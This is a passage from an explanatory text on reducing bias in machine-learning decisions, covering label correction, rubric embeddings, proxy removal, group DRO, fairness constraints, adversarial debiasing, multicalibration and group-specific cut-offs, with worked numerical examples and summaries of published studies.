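A company that can't afford to review everyone may still be able to correct the rates. It can rearrange the earlier equation for label bias, in which $m$ and $n$ are the chances of a wrong label for qualified and unqualified people:

$$p=\frac{p_D-n}{1-m-n}$$

In group B, $m$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 0, so the company doubles each recorded rate. This gives the true rate for each level of CV, even though the company doesn't know which individual labels are wrong.

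It can estimate $m$ by re-annotating a random sample of 60 rejected B applicants, as before. If the sample contains the expected 20 qualified people, the estimate is the correct value of 0.5, but the sample could easily contain only 15. The estimate would then be 0.43, and the corrected rate for strong CVs would be 70% instead of 80%.

The formula also assumes that managers made the same proportion of errors whatever the strength of the CV. If they had been more lenient towards strong candidates, and the recorded rate for strong CVs was 57%, doubling it would give an impossible 114%. That would reveal the mistake, but a smaller departure from the assumption might go unnoticed.

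In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) build a similar correction into training. Their method weights each group's errors separately and adjusts the weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to supply the error rates. They added label bias to the training data of three standard datasets and tested on the original labels. Their method generally predicted those labels best. Two methods that forced the groups' results closer together produced smaller gaps between groups but made worse predictions.

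The method's theory assumes that the features are unrelated to group, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is never quite true in practice. If the groups in Record 1 were women and men, this assumption would hold for CV strength but not for a feature such as membership of a women's sports club.

### Restricting a model to relevant criteria

Another approach leaves the biased labels unchanged and limits the model's inputs. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by random amounts averaging $b$ points. They trained models on the altered scores, selected the top 20% of applicants,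 and used the original scores to evaluate the selections.

Essays and reference letters are usually given to a model as embeddings of the whole text. Standard embeddings revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, which allowed a model to learn the penalty against women. When $b$ was 2.5, the model admitted almost no women.

To measure the penalty, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They showed that the average difference between the two versions' scores should be

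$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_0+2b\,\Delta$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference when the model learns from the original scores. $\Delta$ is how much the changed cues raise the estimated probability that the applicant is male. For the standard embeddings, $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.64 and $\Delta$ was 0.91, so at $b=2.5$ the formula predicts an advantage of about 3.9 points for the male version. If the model's inputs don't reveal gender, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the biased labels have little effect.

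The researchers therefore replaced the embeddings with a "rubric embedding", a list of scores on criteria that matter for admission. They developed 396 criteria with the admissions staff by studying the scoring guide, watching officers make decisions and investigating cases where a draft model's output differed from the officers' decisions. Of these criteria, 335 came from transcripts, 39 from reference letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. A language model then scored each application on each criterion, and the prediction model received these scores but no demographic information.

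The rubric scores were weak predictors of gender, with an AUC of 0.62. Models trained on them showed almost no difference between the male and female versions at any value of $b$. Using these models for admissions also produced the most gender-balanced classes and the highest original scores of all the approaches tested. Adding the standard embeddings back to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores.

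These results assume that the rubric includes nearly everything relevant and that the language model scores it consistently for both groups. The original scores could themselves be biased, although a check using students' later grades gave similar results. The added bias depended only on gender, which is the kind of bias this method handles best.

Isley and colleagues tested a harder case by rewarding applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included these subjects, so the model learned to reward them too. Swapping an applicant's gender still made almost no difference, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew, and eventually it was lower than with the standard embeddings. A rubric can keep a model from penalising women for being women, but it can't keep the model from giving too much weight to a criterion that favours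 men.

A rubric also can't correct the level of the scores. In Record 1, a screener given only CVs would score average candidates in both groups at 0.375 instead of 0.5. As with reweighing, the ranking is right, which is enough for admitting a fixed number of people, but the scores are too low for a fixed cut-off.

Neither study compares rubrics with the six label-correction methods on the same data, so the two studies do not show which works better, but they do suggest when to use each. Label correction can run on any table of data without expert help, but it needs errors that stand out from similar records. A rubric works even when the errors are too consistent to stand out, but only if experts can state what a good decision depends on. Building a rubric also takes far more work than running a correction program.

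### Repairing measurements

Sometimes the labels are right but an input is wrong for one group. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood samples. When the device showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The *Playbook* attributes the problem to the device being developed on mostly White patients. A model that used these readings to decide who needs oxygen would more often miss Black patients who need it.

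The hospital could recalibrate the oximeter by taking readings and blood samples from the same patients, estimating the error for each group, and correcting later readings. Suppose group A's true oxygen level averages 96% and the oximeter reads it correctly. Group B's averages 94%, but the oximeter shows 97%. Subtracting the three-point error from B's readings gives the right average.

Group-specific standardisation is a cheaper method that needs no blood samples. It expresses each reading $x$ as a distance from the average of the person's own group, $\bar{x}_g$, in units of that group's standard deviation, $s_g$:

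$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}_g}{s_g}$$

A reading of 96% in group A and one of 97% in group B would both become zero. The model would then treat the two patients as equally well, although the true level of the patient in group B is two points lower. Standardisation is safe only when the groups have the same distribution of true levels, because any difference in the readings must then come from the instrument.

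Recalibration can remove a consistent error but not random scatter, so if readings scatter more in one group, the hospital needs a better device. Skin tone also varies within any racial group, so a single correction for all Black patients would be too large for some and too small for others. It would be better to base the correction on measured skin tone, and a device that reads accurately on all skin would need no correction.

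In other cases, the problem is a missing feature. Isley and colleagues trained models on the original scores, before adding any bias. These models rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, with a margin of error of 0.56. Yet the officers' own scores showed no significant gender difference among applicants who were similar on the rubric. The researchers suggest that the standard embeddings captured some qualifications poorly, so the models used gender as a substitute for them. Models with fuller information about applicants' academic records showed almost no such bias.

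The same thing may have happened with an Amazon hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". People usually attribute the penalty to biased hiring decisions in the training data, but Isley and colleagues point out that missing job-relevant features could also have caused it. Amazon would have needed to correct the labels if the hiring decisions were biased, or add features if job-relevant ones were missing.

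### Removing proxies

Deleting the protected attribute would not have helped Amazon, just as leaving out race did not help the health care tool. Even after thorough deletion, the remaining data can reveal the attribute. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the applications, a model could still identify applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.81.

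A developer can go further and delete proxies, but has to decide which ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) offers a rule for models trained on a biased label. Removing a feature generally improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, the feature is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or vice versa.

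Neighbourhood can be such a feature in a model that predicts arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again, so including the neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest. But it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, including it makes predictions of crime worse.

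The researchers also tested feature removal on synthetic data modelled on the hospital records from the health care study. They trained one model on 150 features and another on 128 of them, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Both predicted future cost, the biased label. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. A developer who can't replace a biased label can therefore reduce the harm by choosing features carefully.

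The disparate impact remover changes proxies instead of deleting them. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues introduced it in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). It shifts each group's values so that the groups have the same distribution, while keeping people in the same order within their group:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,F_{\text{med}}^{-1}\!\left(F_g(x)\right)$$

Here $F_g(x)$ is a person's rank within group $g$, meaning the share of the group with a value of $x$ or less. $F_{\text{med}}^{-1}$ turns that rank into a new value, the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint of the two values. The developer chooses $\lambda$, from 0 for no change to 1 for full repair.

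For example, suppose the middle applicant in group A scored 70 on a test and the middle applicant in group B scored 60. Full repair gives both 65, and setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives them 67.5 and 62.5. The method requires the group of every new applicant. It also repairs each feature separately, so a combination of repaired features may still reveal an applicant's group. On Record 1 it would leave CV strength unchanged, since both groups already have the same mix of CVs.

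Whether the repair is fair depends on why the scores differ. If the test includes questions that disadvantage B and are unrelated to the job, the 10-point gap is an error and removing it helps. If A's applicants have had more training and the test measures skills the job requires, the repair hides real differences in skill. Removing all information about group has a similar drawback. Isley and colleagues adjusted the standard embeddings so that no feature was correlated with gender, and the resulting models admitted applicants with lower original scores than the rubric models did.

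It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a proxy carries legitimate information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies and simulated the crimes they might later commit, because actual crimes can't be fully observed. Leaving out the place of arrest improved predictions when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record. It made predictions worse when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Where the true outcome is observable but expensive to collect, they suggest collecting it for a small group and using that data to choose the features. The hiring company could use its re-annotated sample to check whether the screener predicts the corrected labels better with or without a suspected proxy.

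## Remedies in the training of a model

Training can still add bias after the hiring company has fixed its data by tracing its missing applicants and correcting its labels. The usual objective counts every error equally, so it favours the larger group. A single model may not suit groups whose patterns differ, and it may rely on a shortcut that fails for some people. If a team stops training early or compresses the finished model, small groups can lose the most accuracy.

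### Training for the worst-served group

Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. Model 1 makes errors on 5% of A and 30% of B, which is 75 people in total, an average error of 7.5%. Model 2 makes errors on 8% of A and 12% of B, which is 84 people in total, an average error of 8.4%. Ordinary training selects Model 1 because its average error is lower. Worst-group training selects Model 2 because its highest group error is 12%, compared with 30% for Model 1.

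The best-known form of worst-group training is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and the expression in brackets is averaged over group $g$. The algorithm first gives every group the same weight. At each step it calculates each group's loss $L_g$, multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change.

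With Model 1's error rates as the losses and $\eta=1$, the weights go from 50% each to 44% for A and 56% for B after one step. If the errors stayed the same, B's weight would reach 92% after ten steps. In practice, B's errors fall as its weight grows, and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the higher error rate.

### Shortcuts, early stopping and compression

A shortcut is a feature that matches the label in most of the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks with known shortcuts. For Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only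 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" were a shortcut to the answer "contradiction".

They grouped the examples by both shortcut and label, so blond men were one group and blond women another. The table shows the lowest test accuracy of any group.

| Task | Length of training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
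|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Full | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Full | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, both kinds of model had memorised the training examples almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to reduce. Stopping early prevented this memorisation. Ordinary training then concentrated errors in the rare groups, while group DRO spread them more evenly across groups and lowered average accuracy by no more than three percentage points. A strong penalty on large internal values had a similar effect on the two image tasks.

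Early stopping therefore helps the worst-served group only when combined with a suitable objective. The same may be true of pruning, which also limits what a model can fit, although Sagawa and colleagues did not test it. At a minimum, a team that compresses a model should compare each group's accuracy before and after.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In one Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a number the developer tunes. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 3,500.

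### Choosing the groups

Group DRO can only use the groups that a developer defines, and the obvious groups can be the wrong ones. Researchers found that a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex, but balancing the numbers of men and women in its training data did not help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts to a diagnosis, and these appeared at different rates in images of men and women.

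*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in four tasks. In one, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and a pacemaker in the image was the shortcut. Pacemaker and disease went together in 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other, but were unrelated in the test images. The table shows the results of group DRO and of resampling, each averaged over all four tasks, with the groups named as in the X-ray task.

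| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, disease and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Weighting the images by their combination of pacemaker and disease narrowed the gap between the sexes the most. It could reduce the accuracy of predicting disease from the pacemaker to 50%, which made this shortcut no better than chance. Weighting men against women could only bring the shortcut's accuracy to somewhere between 80% and 95%.

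The declines in the table from grouping by sex are small enough to be noise. But across all four methods that Alloula and colleagues tested, grouping by the attribute that showed the gap lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. They advise against using these methods when a team doesn't know whether its groups are related to the cause of the bias.

It can also be hard to tell which group is worst served. Training involves random choices, such as the order of examples, which developers fix with a number called a seed. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their seeds and found that the worst-served combination of attributes changed in 53% to 64% of pairs. A team that picks its target group after a single training run may be responding to chance.

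Another obstacle is that many datasets don't record the attributes needed for group labels. Even imperfect labels can help. Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO and resampling performed worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still better than ordinary training. Some methods train without group labels by giving more weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong, or by inferring hidden groups from the data, but developers often still need the labels to choose among the resulting models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to select the final version of every method it compared, including those that trained without them.

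A substitute that requires no group labels is to select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label category, such as "diseased". On six datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that this gave worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best possible choice, on average, compared with 15 points below when selecting by overall accuracy.

### When one model does not fit every group

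Worst-group training is a poor remedy for aggregation bias, in which the same input means different things in different groups. Suppose a blood test predicts complications above a reading of 6 in group A and above 7 in group B. In each group, 20% of people have readings spread evenly between 6 and 7. Ordinary training on 900 people from A and 100 from B would put a single cut-off at 6, which misclassifies 20% of B and nobody in A. Worst-group training would move the cut-off to 6.5, giving each group an error rate of 10%, whereas a separate cut-off for each group would remove all the errors.

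The simplest remedy is therefore to train a separate model for each group. But B's model would learn from only 100 people, so it might be less accurate than a shared model even though the groups differ. A team can compare the two by testing them on people from B who are in neither model's training data.

Partly shared models are a compromise. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach by Cynthia Dwork and others that splits the data by group and then uses transfer learning, which carries over what one model has learned to another. A neural network can instead share its early layers, which extract useful features, and have a separate final layer for each group. Alloula and colleagues tested a version in which the final layer with the strongest response makes the prediction, so the system doesn't need to know a new person's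 group. When they used a final layer for each pacemaker status, AUC on the X-ray task rose by 0.07.

### Constraints on the gap between groups

A developer can also set a limit on the gap between groups and look for the most accurate model within it. For demographic parity, the problem is

$$\min\ P(\hat{Y}\neq Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat{Y}=1)\right|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every group } a$$

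The difficulty is that most training software can't handle such a constraint. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues turns it into a series of ordinary training runs with weighted examples:

1. Train a model without any penalty.
2. Measure how far each group's acceptance rate is from the overall rate, and increase the penalty on any gap that exceeds the limit.
3. Convert the penalties into a cost or discount for accepting members of each group.
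4. Use these costs to weight the examples, then train again.
5. Repeat until further changes to the penalties or the model would make almost no difference.

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, the groups are the same size, and the model accepts people from A too often. A penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1 on A's excess adds 0.1 to the loss for accepting someone from A and subtracts 0.1 from the loss for accepting someone from B. Rejecting a qualified person from B then has a loss of 1, and accepting them has a loss of −0.1, so the example gets a weight of 1.1, the difference between the two. By the same calculation, unqualified people from A also get a weight of 1.1, while qualified people from A and unqualified people from B get 0.9. If the reduction for B rose above 1, the method would treat even unqualified people from B as people to accept.

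Reweighing sets its weights once, from the data, whereas the reductions method keeps adjusting them in response to the model's decisions. In tests on four datasets in 2018, reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. The reductions method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and an adjustment to the model's outputs after training. The reductions method can also be used without knowing a new applicant's group.

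The final classifier picks one of the models from all the rounds at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. A developer who wants a single model can try a grid of penalty values and keep the best result, but this becomes impractical with more than a few groups. The constraint also holds only on the training data, which is a problem for small groups. The margin of error for new people shrinks roughly with the square root of a group's size, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for one of 10,000.

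Reductions works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, note that such general methods may give up some performance, while methods designed for one type of model can be more effective but don't carry over to others. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data that protect people's privacy. Reductions was the only method applied during training that consistently improved fairness, but it closed less of the gap than methods applied before or after training.

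### Levelling down

A company can meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. Suppose the company could also choose Model 3, which is wrong about 30% of the people in each group.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 25 points |
| Model 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 4 points |
| Model 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

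If the company allowed no gap, it would have to choose Model 3, which is much worse than Model 1 for A and no better for B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If the company allowed a gap of up to five points, it could choose Model 2, so a small tolerance can prevent much harm.

Worst-group training would not choose Model 3 over Model 2, but it can still make the better-served group worse off, as Model 2 does by raising group A's error from 5% to 8%. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use a stricter test, in which no group's error may exceed its level under ordinary training. Model 2 fails this test, and they would class it as fairness by compromise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a similar rule that combines equality with a baseline for each group.

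Whether the stricter test is right depends on what is at stake. Model 2 makes 27 more mistakes in A and 18 fewer in B. A hospital might reject it because it would misdiagnose people whom Model 1 diagnoses correctly. A company hiring for a fixed number of jobs can't apply the no-harm rule to acceptances, because each extra person it accepts from B takes a place from someone in A. A lender that can vary the number of loans it makes can help one group without turning away more people from another. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that, in a model of such decisions, giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality can.

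### Constraints computed on biased labels

A check on whether a model meets a constraint is only as reliable as the data it uses. For example, a screener that accepts everyone with a strong CV and nobody else treats groups A and B identically when checked on complete data with correct labels. Checks on the hiring company's two faulty records give different results.

| | Acceptance rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
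|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 25% and 25% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 10% |
| Record 1 (wrong labels) | 25% and 25% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 20% |
| Record 2 (missing people) | 25% and 17.5% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 10% |

On Record 1, a strict equalized odds constraint would rule out this screener, because 60 of B's qualified applicants with strong CVs appear in the data as unqualified. On Record 2, a strict demographic parity constraint would rule it out. A constraint on the true positive rate alone would allow the screener on both records, but only because the errors and omissions in this example don't depend on the strength of the CV. Developers who choose a constraint because it is the default in their software could therefore push a fair model towards unfair decisions.

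### Removing group information during training

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. The predictor learns to predict the label, and the adversary tries to work out each person's group from the predictor's output or internal representation. The combined objective has two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ L_{\text{label}}(\theta)-\alpha\,L_{\text{group}}(\theta,\phi)$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the predictor's loss, $L_{\text{group}}$ is the adversary's loss, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the two models. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the weight given to hiding the group relative to predicting the label. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the predictor so that the adversary does worse.

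For example, one predictor might have a loss of 0.40 while the adversary identifies groups fairly well, with a loss of 0.30. With $\alpha=1$, the total is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Another predictor has a higher loss of 0.45, but the adversary can only guess between two groups of equal size, so its loss is 0.69. The total is 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24, so training favours the second predictor. This version aims at demographic parity. For equalized odds, the developer also gives the adversary the true label, so training penalizes the predictor only for what its output reveals about the group beyond what the label reveals.

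Adversarial training suits a model that uses signs of group membership as a shortcut, provided the model can discard those signs without losing useful information. In the experiments that accompanied their proof about removing group information, Jones and colleagues altered one group's medical imaging data by removing some cases, corrupting the images or corrupting the labels. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. Adversarial training helped the affected group when the images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart. It gave little benefit for missing cases or wrong labels, which are the problems in the hiring company's records. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it made predictions substantially worse for both.

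Hiding group membership can also narrow one gap between groups and widen another. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a method that makes a model's internal representation independent of group. On the Adult income data, with each model's threshold tuned for performance, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized odds difference rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and accuracy fell from 78% to 69%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, both differences fell. Fewer people pass that threshold because it is much higher than the tuned ones, which limits how large either gap can be.

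### Calibration for overlapping groups

A model can be calibrated for men, for women and for each age group, yet still give misleading scores to older women. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists proposed in 2017, addresses this by requiring calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups. The developer chooses the groups and a tolerance, then runs the following steps, during training or on a finished model:

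1. For each group, take the members who have about the same score.
2. Compare their average score with the share of them who are truly qualified.
3. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift their scores to remove it.
4. Repeat until every group passes at every score.

Suppose 100 people score 0.6 and 60 of them are qualified, so the score looks calibrated. Twenty of these people are older women, of whom only six are qualified, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.3. Of the other 80 people, 54 are qualified, a rate of 0.675. This exceeds their score of 0.6 by more than the tolerance of 0.05, so the algorithm then raises their scores to 0.675.

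The process must end because every correction reduces the total squared error of the scores. Lowering the older women's scores, for example, reduces it from 6.0 to 4.2. Multicalibration therefore doesn't reduce overall accuracy, as a fairness constraint can. It needs enough people at each score to estimate the share who are qualified, and with only 20 people that estimate could easily be wrong by 20 points. It also can't detect biased labels. On Record 1, it would accept scores for B's applicants that are half as high as they should be.

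### Results across datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and found that the type of problem mattered more than the method. In one experiment, they rebalanced the data for either the early layers of a network, which extract features, or the final layer, which makes the decision. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

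| Problem in the training data | Rebalancing the early layers | Rebalancing the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| One label is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| One group is rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| One group is absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues found that when the problem was a shortcut or a rare label, retraining the network's last step was enough, because the network had already learned the right features and only used them badly. When a group was rare, the features themselves needed to improve. No rebalancing method helped when a group was absent. Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower precision, so a medical model that missed fewer patients in the worst-served group could raise more false alarms.

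More recent benchmarks are less encouraging. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) applied seven methods to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random seeds each. Many of the changes in fairness or accuracy were no larger than 0.01. Adversarial debiasing and the grid version of reductions often ranked well, but their ranks varied widely, and adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but sharply reduced accuracy. For every method, the results depended on how easily the other features revealed the protected attribute.

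Tan and colleagues found that most specialised methods did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training on images. Their benchmark included group DRO, and one of its tasks was recognising wavy hair in CelebA. Yet in the 2019 tests, group DRO had raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41% to 88%.

The two CelebA tasks posed different problems. Sagawa and colleagues knew that sex was a shortcut to hair colour and used that shortcut to define their groups. Tan and colleagues compared men and women without a known shortcut, and say that each of their datasets mixes several sources of bias. This difference is consistent with what Alloula and colleagues found, that these methods depend on groups that reflect the cause of the bias.

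A team that doesn't know the cause of a bias can first try options that take less work. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model, and its learning rate affected both fairness and accuracy, while the depth of the network mattered less. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, often improved both. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar search for tabular data. The program tries different settings for a standard classifier and flips the protected attribute in some of the training records. It returns a range of models with different balances of accuracy and demographic parity, and the people responsible for the decision choose among them. In 11 tests, it made standard classifiers significantly fairer and about as accurate as before.

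## Remedies applied to scores and decisions

A college or hospital that buys a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it. But once it receives a score for each person, it can set a different cut-off for each group, change some of the decisions, or rescale the scores. Most of these post-processing methods require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

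Suppose an employer buys a screening tool and tests it on two groups, A and B, each with 300 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants. With one cut-off score for everyone, qualified applicants in B pass less often than those in A. The employer then lowers B's cut-off until the two rates match.

| | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
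| Group A | 240 | 60 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, same cut-off | 180 | 30 | 60% | 10% |
| Group B, lower cut-off | 240 | 66 | 80% | 22% |

The gap in true positive rates falls from 20 percentage points to zero, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 10 points to 2. The employer needs only the scores, groups and true outcomes of a test sample to find the new cut-off.

A separate cut-off works best when all of one group's scores are off by the same amount. If every score in B were five points too low but otherwise as good as A's, lowering B's cut-off by five points would fully correct the error. B would then pass 240 qualified and 60 unqualified people, as A does. The six extra unqualified people in the table show that the screener also ranks B's applicants slightly less accurately.

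Moving a cut-off can't repair poor ranking, because it changes how many people in group B pass but not how they are ranked. If B's scores were random, a cut-off that passed 240 of its qualified applicants would also pass about 240 of its unqualified ones. To rank them better, the screener would need better information about B's applicants.

### Equalizing both error rates

Hardt and colleagues showed how to remove the remaining two-point gap by making some decisions at random. For a system that outputs only "pass" or "fail", their method sets one probability of accepting people who passed and another for people who failed, separately for each of the two groups. A standard optimisation routine finds the four probabilities that equalise both error rates across the groups with the lowest expected loss.

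The employer can equalize the rates by keeping B's new decisions and changing A's. It randomly selects 2 of the 300 A applicants who passed to reject and 8 of the 300 who failed to accept. On average, the rejections remove 1.6 qualified and 0.4 unqualified people, and the acceptances add 1.6 qualified and 6.4 unqualified people. A then has 240 qualified and 66 unqualified people accepted, the same as B.

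This makes decisions about A less accurate without helping B. Under equalized odds, the group whose members the scores rank least accurately limits how accurate decisions can be for every group. If B's scores were random, the employer would have to ignore A's scores too.

When a system produces numerical scores, the method can use two cut-offs per group. It accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. If only the true positive rates need to be equal, one cut-off per group is enough and no randomness is needed.

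Hardt and colleagues estimated what these rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They assumed the lender profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
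| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same cut-off for everyone, black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than their white counterparts. The scores also predicted default less accurately for minority groups, so the problem was more than a shift in scores. This lower accuracy is why equalized odds cost so much and made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

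Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear the cost, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better information. They recommend their method only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### Changing decisions near the cut-off

Reject option classification changes only the decisions about which the model is least certain. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of short guides to bias mitigation methods, it gives the favourable outcome to people in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to people in the advantaged group when their scores fall within a band around the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, an employer accepts an applicant from the disadvantaged group who scores 0.45 and rejects one from the advantaged group who scores 0.55.

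This is equivalent to using a cut-off of 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, so it can correct shifted scores but not poor ranking. It is also less flexible than setting the cut-offs separately, because it moves them by equal distances in opposite directions. Its effect depends on how many people in each group score within the band.

*Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) compared separate cut-offs with reject option classification at a New York hospital system, using one model concerned with asthma and another with hospital readmission. The criteria for success were gaps between groups below five percentage points, a loss of accuracy below 10%, and a change in the number of alerts below 20%. Separate cut-offs met all three criteria, but reject option classification did not.

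### Recalibrating scores by group

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of people in the same group, with the same score, who turned out to be qualified:

$$R'=P(Y=1\mid R=r,\ A=a)$$

In practice, developers fit a curve to the test data because few people have exactly the same score. A common choice is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It therefore keeps people in the same order within their group, apart from creating ties. Like a separate cut-off, recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low but not scores that rank people badly. (Multicalibration extends the idea to overlapping groups.)

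Recalibration also depends on correct labels. On the hiring company's Record 1, recalibrating against the managers' labels would leave B's scores at half their correct level, while recalibrating against an accurately relabelled sample would double them. A separate cut-off chosen to equalize true positive rates could select the right people even with the old labels, but only because the managers' errors did not depend on the strength of the CV.

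Even accurate recalibration leaves groups with different error rates when their true rates of qualification differ. A variant called calibrated equalized odds can therefore equalize false positive rates or false negative rates, but not both. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) tested this and six other methods and found that narrowing the gap for one protected attribute can widen it for another. A team that adjusts scores by sex should therefore also check the results by age.

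### Comparison with changes to training

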